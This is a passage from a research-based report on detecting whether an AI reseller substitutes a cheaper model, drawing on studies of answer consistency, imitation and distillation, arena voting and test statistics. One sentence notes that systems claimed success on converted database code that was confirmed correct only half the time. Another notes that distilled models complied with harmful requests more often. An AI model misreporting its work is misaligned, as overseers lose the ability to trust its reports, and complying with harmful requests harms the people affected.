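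*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) may help explain that fall. The study put short factual questions to five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, the researchers drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. On questions like these, a larger model mostly loses the errors that repeated sampling would expose, so a greater share of its remaining errors are self-consistent. That would reduce incoherence on easy questions in the way that Hägele and colleagues observed.

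Reasoning length had a more regular effect than model size. Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with reasoning length in every model and task they measured. Since hard questions tend to need more reasoning, they also compared answers to the same question, splitting each question's samples at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. Telling a model to reason for longer had a different and much weaker effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.

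Variation in a system's answers partly reflects how long it happened to reason, which a tester may not be able to see through an API. A cheap model that answers at once might look more consistent simply because it has fewer steps in which to diverge.

### Reworded questions

Rewording tests something closer to understanding. A system that knows a fact should give it however someone phrases the question.

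In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 34 models and six multiple-choice tests. They used GPT-4o mini to write five new versions of each question, kept the answer options in the same order, and always took the model's most probable answer. On average, models gave the same answer to the original question and all five new versions for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the test.

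The researchers then compared each model's accuracy with the share of questions on which it never changed its answer. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the correlation was +0.79, so the more accurate ones were generally more consistent. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more accurate ones were generally less consistent.

The negative correlation may be due to weak models that chose the same option number for every question. Four of the weakest models, from three developers, have identical scores on all six tests when rounded to two decimal places: 0.22, 0.25, 0.23, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.25. Random guessing among four options would give about 0.25, but four models guessing separately would be unlikely to match so closely on every test, so they most likely all chose the same number throughout. A model that does this is completely consistent but shows no knowledge. The larger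 group contained no model close to chance, which may be why its correlation was so clear.

A tester who already knew a system was large could therefore treat consistent answers as some evidence of capability. But size is usually one of the things the tester is trying to find out.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models without random sampling, including six sizes of Qwen 3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered freely instead of choosing from a list. Automatic checks discarded any rewording that changed a question's meaning, and human annotators agreed with the results in 92% to 98% of cases. Averaged over four tests, the larger Qwen models were more accurate and more stable, and switching on long reasoning improved both. The Qwen comparison is the best support here for a link between consistency and capability, because the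 models come from one family and received the same questions.

However, the link depends on the questions. The next table compares GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. "Changed" is the share of questions whose grade differed between wordings. The possible grades on SimpleQA were correct, incorrect and not attempted.

| Qwen 3 model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K changed | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA changed |
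|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7% | 48% | 0.0% | 8% |
| 1.7B | 83.1% | 32% | 1.1% | 47% |
| 4B | 90.8% | 23% | 1.7% | 43% |
| 8B | 93.2% | 21% | 3.0% | 36% |
| 14B | 94.6% | 17% | 5.0% | 38% |
| 32B | 94.2% | 16% | 4.2% | 35% |

On the mathematics problems, the larger the model, the less often it changed. On SimpleQA, the smallest model had no correct answers and was by far the most stable of the six. Two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were even more stable, changing on 4% and 5% of the questions respectively, and both had accuracy below 1%. In a related trial on some of the same questions, each of them did not attempt an answer more than 95% of the time, so their consistency came mostly from not attempting answers. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy of all 13 models on SimpleQA, 38%, and changed on 30% of the questions.

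Grades also hide some variation, because two different wrong answers to a SimpleQA question both count as incorrect. A model that named a different wrong person each time would look perfectly consistent.

### Variety in open-ended answers

Many requests have no single right answer, and a user making one may want variety. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,100 such prompts, including "Tell me a riddle" and requests from real users. The researchers sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 models at a temperature of 1. They used a trained classifier to group answers that a user would regard as essentially the same, then counted the groups. The classifier matched human judgement 79% of the time, so small differences in the counts mean little.

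The smallest models produced the most variety. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7 distinct answers in ten, while the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters averaged 2.5 and 3.2. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.7 at 2 billion parameters to 3.0 at 27 billion. GPT-4o was an exception, averaging 2.9 against 2.7 for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model when the study appeared, had the lowest average, at 1.8.

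These results count against the idea that stock answers are a sign of a cheap model, but they don't justify the opposite rule. An answer can be distinct because it is inventive or because it makes no sense, so the researchers also calculated a score out of 10 that gives credit only for new answers and weights them by quality. Llama 3.2 1B fell to 2.8, about level with the 70-billion-parameter model's 2.9, while Gemma 2 2B had the highest score, 4.6. A system that gives varied answers could be a small model with good ideas or one that has become incoherent, and someone would have to read the answers to find out.

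Models tend to repeat both themselves and one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of model-request pairs, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

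*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much of this is real repetition. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8, because answers to one request share a topic and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even when the ideas differ. Pairs in the original study still passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Neither study collected a matching set of human answers, which would show how much repetition is normal.

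Both groups found one very popular idea. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compared it to a river in 80.5% of answers in the newer study. A tester who gets three river metaphors in a row therefore learns almost nothing about which model is answering or how good it is. Presentation can also distort the count, because five of the 15 models often replied with several metaphors at once, which made the collection as a whole look far more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety, so a seller's hidden instructions could do the same.

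### Disagreement as a warning about one answer

The evidence is much stronger for a more modest use of consistency, which is deciding when to check an answer. A user who repeats a question and gets conflicting answers has good reason to check them, whichever model is responding.

Whether agreement between runs makes an answer more likely to be right depends on how often the system is right and how many wrong answers are possible. If a system has a 60% chance of being right on a two-way question, an answer that it gives in two independent runs is right with probability 0.36/0.52, or 69%. With ten equally likely wrong answers, two runs rarely make the same mistake, and the probability rises to 96%. But if the system has only a 40% chance of being right on the two-way question, an answer it gives twice is right just 31% of the time, so agreement makes the user more confident in an answer that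 is probably wrong.

Mehta tested how well consistency detects wrong answers. The results are in AUROC, the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best consistency measure for each model scored between 0.62 (Claude) and 0.78 (Gemini). In a smaller comparison of three models, consistency scored 0.65 to 0.74, while the models' own confidence ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55, close to guessing.

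A user can choose to accept an answer only when three runs agree. This raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, 6 to 14 points higher than a single run. It also took three times the computation and left 38% to 46% of the questions without an accepted answer. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. A majority vote of three runs added at most 2 points for any model, because many errors were the same each time.

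Those repeated errors limit what a consistency test can detect, however many times the model is run. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a method that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Across four models, it had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since the researchers had selected errors on which all the samples agreed. More worryingly, such errors do not become rarer in larger models.

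A second model can catch some self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also trained detectors to spot self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B. A detector that read Qwen's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.83, while one that read Llama 3.1 70B's activity as it processed the same answers reached 0.87. An ordinary customer could get part of this benefit by asking an unrelated model the same question. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the customer can't tell which from the conflict alone.

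### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies tried to identify the better of two unlabelled systems from consistency alone. Their results suggest that this would work in some cases, such as the Qwen 3 models on school mathematics, and fail badly in others, such as the same models on SimpleQA. The method would work only if the more capable system were the more consistent one on the questions used, and the tester would have no way of knowing that in advance.

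A comparison would be fairer if both systems ran with the same temperature and other sampling settings, prompt, amount of reasoning and access to tools, with a new conversation for each run and no stored answers. This can be difficult even in a careful experiment. Mehta had to add a top-p setting for Gemini 3 Pro to make its answers vary at all. For agents, the program that connects the model to its tools matters too. When Xu and colleagues changed that program and its instructions, Kimi K2.6's average score on 25 tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.64. A reseller's customer usually can't see or match these conditions.

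The questions would have to be moderately difficult for both systems. If they are too easy, both systems will be consistently right, and if they are too hard, a system may be consistent only because it always fails or declines. Questions with many plausible wrong answers work better than true-or-false ones because wrong answers are less likely to match by chance. The tester should also count refusals separately and compare the meaning of answers rather than their wording.

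The test also needs enough repetition. Mehta gives a bound for how far the agreement seen in a sample may be from its true level. At 95% confidence, the margin is up to 43 percentage points with ten runs of a single question and up to 30 with 20 runs. These figures are cautious, and averaging over a few hundred questions narrows the uncertainty considerably.

The most important condition is that the tester knows the right answers, because otherwise they can't tell a consistently right system from a consistently wrong one. But a tester who knows the answers can rank the systems by accuracy, which is a more direct measure of capability than consistency. Consistency is still useful for choosing between two systems with similar accuracy. A firm that runs an agent unattended might well prefer one that always fails on the same 20% of tasks to one that fails on a random 20%, because the firm can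 learn which tasks to avoid.

A firm that suspects its discounted Fable 5.2 is a cheaper model could also ask the endpoint and Anthropic's own API the same questions, at the same settings, and compare how consistent their answers are. A good result would be a matching level of consistency, whether high or low. The firm would learn more by comparing the full distributions of answers.

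## Why answers that look good can mislead

Most users judge an AI system by reading its answers. A clear, confident and well-organised answer looks like the work of a capable model, but a much cheaper model can learn to write the same way. Readers can judge which of two answers they like (preference), which is right (correctness) or which model wrote each one (recognition), and these are different judgements. Researchers have mostly tested preference and correctness, and have found that readers sometimes prefer the wrong answer.

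### The 2023 imitation study

In early 2023, several groups trained small public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitation models.

They started with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Their training data was mostly ChatGPT output that people had already shared: about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with bots on Discord. They then trained the models to predict ChatGPT's replies, using up to 150 million tokens.

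To test preference, the researchers had 71 crowd workers compare answers to 255 new prompts. The workers saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better one or called a tie. Three people rated each pair. They judged about 70% of the imitation answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it does not mean that people preferred the imitations.

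Tests of correctness gave very different results. The next table shows the percentage of right answers on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Questions and answers like those in the test | 22% | 27% |

Imitating ChatGPT broadly made both models worse at factual questions and did not improve their scores on MMLU or a coding test. Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the factual test, the larger model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. An imitation model can therefore do well on a test that resembles its training data and remain weak elsewhere.

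Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the models copied ChatGPT's style. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure of style | LLaMA, untrained | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
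| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as rated by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model had learned ChatGPT's tone after the first 20 million tokens, and its layout came close to ChatGPT's by 150 million. In one example, the researchers asked how one method of training AI systems by reward improves on an older one. Both models gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

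Style is easier to copy than knowledge because the same tone and layout appear in almost every conversation in the imitation data, tens of thousands of times in all, while any particular fact may appear once or not at all. A base model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which uses roughly a thousand times as much text. Copying a stronger model's answers may even do harm, because training a model to state facts it has not learned teaches it to guess confidently.

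The raters did respond to ability to some extent. Their ratings stopped rising as the researchers added more imitation data, but they rose with the size of the base model, and larger base models were also more accurate. The raters also lacked some of the best evidence, because the researchers had removed coding prompts, whose answers crowd workers could not reliably check.

### Training on a stronger model's reasoning

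The 2023 result no longer holds for every imitation model. Developers now start from much better base models, train them on a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers, and often discard examples that reach a wrong answer. They can also collect far more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories gathered more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over a hundred times as many as the 2023 study used.

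The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach after building the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 curated examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two results for the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where answers are numbers and a confident tone can't raise the score. The model solved 72.6% of the problems after training on R1's output, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for right answers.

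In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the polished answer. They gave 20,480 mathematics problems to Qwen3-32B and kept only solutions with the right result. They then trained one copy of the smaller Qwen3-14B base model on the full reasoning and another on the final write-ups alone. The last column below shows a separate model's rating of answers to open-ended requests, where higher is better.

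| Training of Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Rated answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 0.53 |
| Final write-ups only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 2.11 |
| Full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 1.42 |

The model trained on full reasoning improved in coding and science, even though all its training examples were mathematical. The model trained on write-ups had the best rating for open-ended answers but solved about a quarter as many competition problems as the first model. Someone choosing between them based on their everyday answers could easily pick the weaker reasoner.

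Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same base model on mathematical reasoning from the same teacher. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 13% to 52% and its science score from 42.6% to 55.9%. However, its coding score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% and its instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%. Ren and colleagues found similarly weak transfer after one pass through their data, but performance in other subjects recovered and then improved over eight passes. Some of the failures that Huan and colleagues observed may therefore come from stopping training too early.

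More training does not help every model. The smallest model Ren and colleagues tested, which had 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long. It had apparently copied the length of the reasoning without learning to reason, much like the imitations of 2023. The training also had a drawback for larger models, which complied with harmful requests more often afterwards.

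Imitating a teacher model more closely doesn't necessarily make a model better at solving new problems. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 with models trained on reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Those trained on DeepSeek-R1 matched their teacher's text more closely but solved fewer new problems, because they had also picked up its habit of exploring redundant lines of thought. Useful habits carry over too. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced reasoning steps in trained models' answers to unseen questions back to the teacher model, and found that these steps tended to accompany correct results.

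The gap between an imitation and a stronger model can depend heavily on the test. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) includes two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, one trained on a small curated set of reasoning examples and the other on DeepSeek's large set. On GPQA, the first scored 60.1% and the second 59.6%, but on AIME the first scored 36.7% and the second 83.3%. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that a model that had copied only reasoning patterns improved mainly on problems its base model could already solve often, whereas one of DeepSeek's trained models also improved on problems its base model had almost never solved.

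Unfamiliar tasks may expose further weaknesses. In May 2026, *how far behind are open models* compared open models, whose weights are published, with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. This is only indirect evidence about imitation, since not every open model is an imitation. According to the analysis, outside providers may also have served degraded copies of the open models, which would exaggerate the gap. The newsletter Interconnects notes that open models trail badly on a few unfamiliar tests but do unexpectedly well on many others.

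### What blind votes reward

Public "arenas" run large-scale blind comparisons. A user enters a prompt and votes between answers from two unnamed models, and the site then reveals their names. These votes measure preference. Nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct or asks the voter to identify the model.

Arenas usually turn votes into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β. To correct for style, analysts add a term for differences in presentation:

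P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ × Δ)))

Here Δ is the difference in some feature, such as length, and γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The corrected strengths estimate how the models would rank if their answers matched on the measured style features.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this correction to length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

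A larger study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After accounting for all the features together, it found that a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same difference in variety of vocabulary with 17%. These effects are modest for a single vote, since an 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. But models differ consistently in style, so the effects add up over many votes, and the full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

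On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. However, Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that corrected rankings track capability better. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after correcting for formatting, a difference well within the margin of error, and 0.64 after the full correction.

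Correcting for presentation can remove useful information along with the bias. A longer answer may be longer because it explains more, and a capable model may organise its answers better. Both arena studies are observational, so they cannot show whether such answers are preferred for their presentation or their content. Separating the two would require an experiment that changed the presentation and kept the content the same.

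The correlation of 0.72 shows that thousands of blind votes carry information about capability, but they can still put individual models in the wrong order. Even after the live correction, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 12th and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27th, although the Pro model scores 154.9 on the Epoch index and the older Flash model 140.3. A customer who makes only a handful of comparisons has much weaker evidence than the arena provides.

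### Judges who cannot check the answer

Judges' preferences mislead most when the judges cannot find the mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Crowd workers can see at a glance that an answer is short, but may have to look up a fact to know it is wrong.

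Expertise helps if the expert reads closely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), legal specialists assessed judgments that several models had written for a Polish qualifying exam. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% on the knowledge questions when it could look up legal texts, but the models' legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate on average. One specialist commented that the writing "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A language model's grades differed substantially from the specialists' grades.

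A model judge is cheap and can predict human preferences well. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers. When neither the person nor the model judge called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. But this agreement doesn't help when people are wrong. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's ratings of the imitation models followed the same trends as the crowd workers', though GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures.

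Adding more model judges may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one automated judge made when grading answers to health questions. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In the study's main comparisons, their combined verdict never beat the most accurate single judge, although the researchers chose that judge after seeing the results.

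Model judges are more reliable when they have something specific to check. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced a single overall judge of mathematical proofs with five specialised ones. One checked the final answer, and the others looked for particular kinds of faulty step. Together they had an F1 score of 0.93 against human labels, where 1 is perfect and both missed errors and false alarms lower the score.

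### Running a blind comparison

The software firm with discounted access to Fable 5.2 could compare the reseller's answers with those from Anthropic's own API. Someone other than the judges should collect the answers, remove any model names and hide the price and response time. The answers in each pair should appear in random order, or judges can see every pair in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, shows judges both orders. It leaves verdicts that change with the order out of its ranking and reports them separately.

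Both systems should get the same instructions on length and format, such as plain text of no more than 200 words. The firm should not cut long answers short, since that may remove the part that makes one of them better. A strict limit can also hide a real difference, so the firm may want to compare some answers in their original form too.

Each judge should write down the error or advantage that decided the verdict. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which human annotators did not notice when researchers had swapped their stated preference for the opposite one, so a vote without a reason may not reflect a considered opinion. A written reason also lets a colleague check the verdict.

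The choice of prompts matters just as much, because a general question about good programming practice would mostly test style. The firm's programmers have an advantage over the crowd workers of 2023 because they can run code. They could use bugs they have already fixed in their own projects, provided the fixes are not public, and check whether each answer passes their tests. The bugs should be hard enough that a cheaper model fails on some of them.

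The firm also needs enough pairs. If judges prefer the better system with probability *p*, the number of pairs required is roughly:

*n* = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

This assumes independent verdicts with no ties, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. The table compares the result with the more cautious advice in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a study of how natural AI-written Chinese sounds.

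| True preference for the better system | Pairs needed by the formula | Pairs the study recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 60 |
| 65% | 85 | 100 |
| 60% | 194 | 300 |

The study's own two rounds of human judging had only 24 and 16 pairs, enough to detect a preference of about 85% or more.

If the official API clearly does better, the firm has good reason to doubt the reseller's service, but the gap could come from hidden instructions or shorter reasoning rather than another model. An even result is harder to interpret, because the systems may be the same, the substitute may be good at these tasks, or the prompts may be too easy to reveal a difference.

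A reseller that uses a substitute model for only some requests could easily go unnoticed. Suppose judges prefer Fable 5.2 to the substitute 80% of the time, and the reseller sends a quarter of requests to the substitute. The official API would then win only 57.5% of comparisons with the reseller, and the firm would need about 350 pairs of answers to detect the difference.

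## Measuring capability with graded questions

A graded test measures how often a system answers correctly, which readers' preferences often don't show. The tester gives two systems the same questions, marks the answers against a key and compares the scores. The result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks and how many.

The answer key should leave no room for opinion. A program can check a number, a multiple-choice option or code that has to pass a set of tests. An AI judge adds noise. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a judge graded the same items repeatedly at temperature zero and changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. A system's own report of success can't replace an independent check either. The researchers tested 216 pieces of converted database code against a real Oracle database and could confirm only 108 as correct.

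Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right.

### Questions that separate two systems

A question that both systems always solve, or that neither ever solves, doesn't help to tell them apart. If both systems solve 60 questions in a test of 100 and neither solves another 30, the whole difference in their scores comes from the remaining 10. Adding more questions that both solve would bring the two percentages closer together without providing any new information.

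Item response theory, a method from educational testing, expresses this mathematically. It gives each system an ability θ, and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. The probability of a right answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The information one answer gives about ability is *a*² × P × (1 − P), where *a* is the question's discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones) and P is the system's chance of being right. This is greatest when P is 50%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) therefore leaves out questions that every model or no model solved. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), high discrimination adds little when a question's difficulty is far from the system's ability.

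*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a small minority of the questions on three safety tests, including SafetyBench, supplied most of the information.

A pilot can identify the useful questions. The software firm could run each of its already fixed bugs several times through Fable 5.2, using Anthropic's API, and through a few cheaper models, then keep the bugs that Fable 5.2 usually fixes and the cheaper models usually don't. It should use several cheaper models because a bug that one can't fix may be easy for another. The firm should then run the chosen bugs again and ignore the pilot scores, which would exaggerate the gap because some bugs will have been selected by chance.

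### How many questions a test needs

Even a well-chosen question gives an uncertain result, so the tester needs enough of them for the luck to average out. If a system is right with probability *p*, its score on *n* independent questions has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two systems that answer separate sets of questions, the standard error is:

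SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the tester treats a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time. For a power of 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

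*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is 2.8 squared. The next table applies the formula to GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the cheaper model that one reseller in Zhang and colleagues' audit apparently served in its place. The researchers tested both models with the same prompts and settings.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.61% | 14.44% |
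| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.93% | 3.33% |
| Gap | 1.68 points | 11.11 points |
| Independent questions needed per system | about 13,700 | about 100 |
| Questions in the test | 198 | 30 |
| Power of a single run | about 6% | about 34% |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. The gap on AIME is 6.6 times as large as on GPQA, which alone reduces the number needed by a factor of 44. The rest of the reduction comes from the low scores, which vary less from sample to sample than scores near 50%.

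Neither test is long enough by itself. A single run of GPQA would detect the difference only slightly more often than it would raise a false alarm. AIME would detect it more often but would still miss it about two times in three. *USA* (2026), a study of training methods for AI agents, explains that AIME consists of two papers of 15 problems each. Reaching 100 problems would therefore take more than three years' worth of papers. These detection rates also assume that the published scores are exact, but with only 30 problems, the true gap on AIME could be much smaller or larger than 11 points.

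The difficulty of the questions can matter as much as their number. The next table is for two systems whose abilities differ by two units, with *a* set to 1. Question difficulty ranges from four units below the midpoint between the two abilities to four units above it.

| Difficulty of the questions | Stronger system | Weaker system | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (−4) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 245 |
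| Easy (−2) | 95.3% | 73.1% | 39 |
| Midway between the systems (0) | 73.1% | 26.9% | 15 |
| Hard (+2) | 26.9% | 4.7% | 39 |
| Very hard (+4) | 4.7% | 0.7% | 245 |

The approximation is rough for numbers as small as 15, but the pattern is reliable. A tester can learn more from 40 questions of the right difficulty than from 200 badly chosen ones.

### Repeated questions and paired comparisons

Zhang and colleagues ran each test three times and averaged the results. On AIME, each model gave 90 answers; GPT-4o-mini got 13 right and Qwen2.5-7B got 3. Ninety is close to the 100 that the formula requires, but the answers cover only 30 problems. Asking a model the same problem 100 times would show precisely how often it solves that problem, but almost nothing about how it would do on others.

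Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester asks *n* questions *K* times each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = (variance between questions + variance within questions / *K*) / *n*

Asking each question more than once reduces only the variance within questions, which comes from a system giving different answers to the same question. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking every question twice reduces the total variance by a third and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it.

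Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a system may always solve a question that it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and always fail one that it would otherwise solve 40% of the time. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions, which asking each question repeatedly cannot reduce. In another, it also changes the average score.

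Different versions of one question are not fully independent either. MGSM, a mathematics test, translates each problem into many languages, and DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for these groups, the standard error nearly doubled on MGSM and tripled on DROP. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as cutting the number of independent questions to a ninth. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a question and all its paraphrases as one unit. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

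A better way to save questions is to give both systems the same ones and compare the results question by question. Some of the luck then cancels out, because an unusually hard question counts against both systems. If *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the systems gets right, the number needed becomes:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

On AIME, *d* would be smallest if GPT-4o-mini solved every problem that Qwen2.5-7B solves. It would then equal the 11.11% gap between their scores, and the number of questions needed would drop from about 100 to 63. On GPQA, *d* would be 49% if the two models' successes were unrelated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance when the two models have similar scores. That would reduce *d* to about 25% and the number of GPQA questions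 needed to about 6,900, which is still 35 times as many as the test contains.

Pairing and repeats work best together, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions and repeats reduce the variation within them. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. When two models answer separate sets of questions, with one answer to each question, their scores typically have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

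The combination helps less if the questions that are hard for one system are less often hard for the other. Miller works through a case with 198 questions, the same number as GPQA Diamond, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' chances of success. With ten runs instead of one, the smallest gap that a paired test can detect with 80% power falls from 13.2 points to 7.5. A firm that wants to detect a much smaller gap needs new questions.

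### Leaked questions and training for the test

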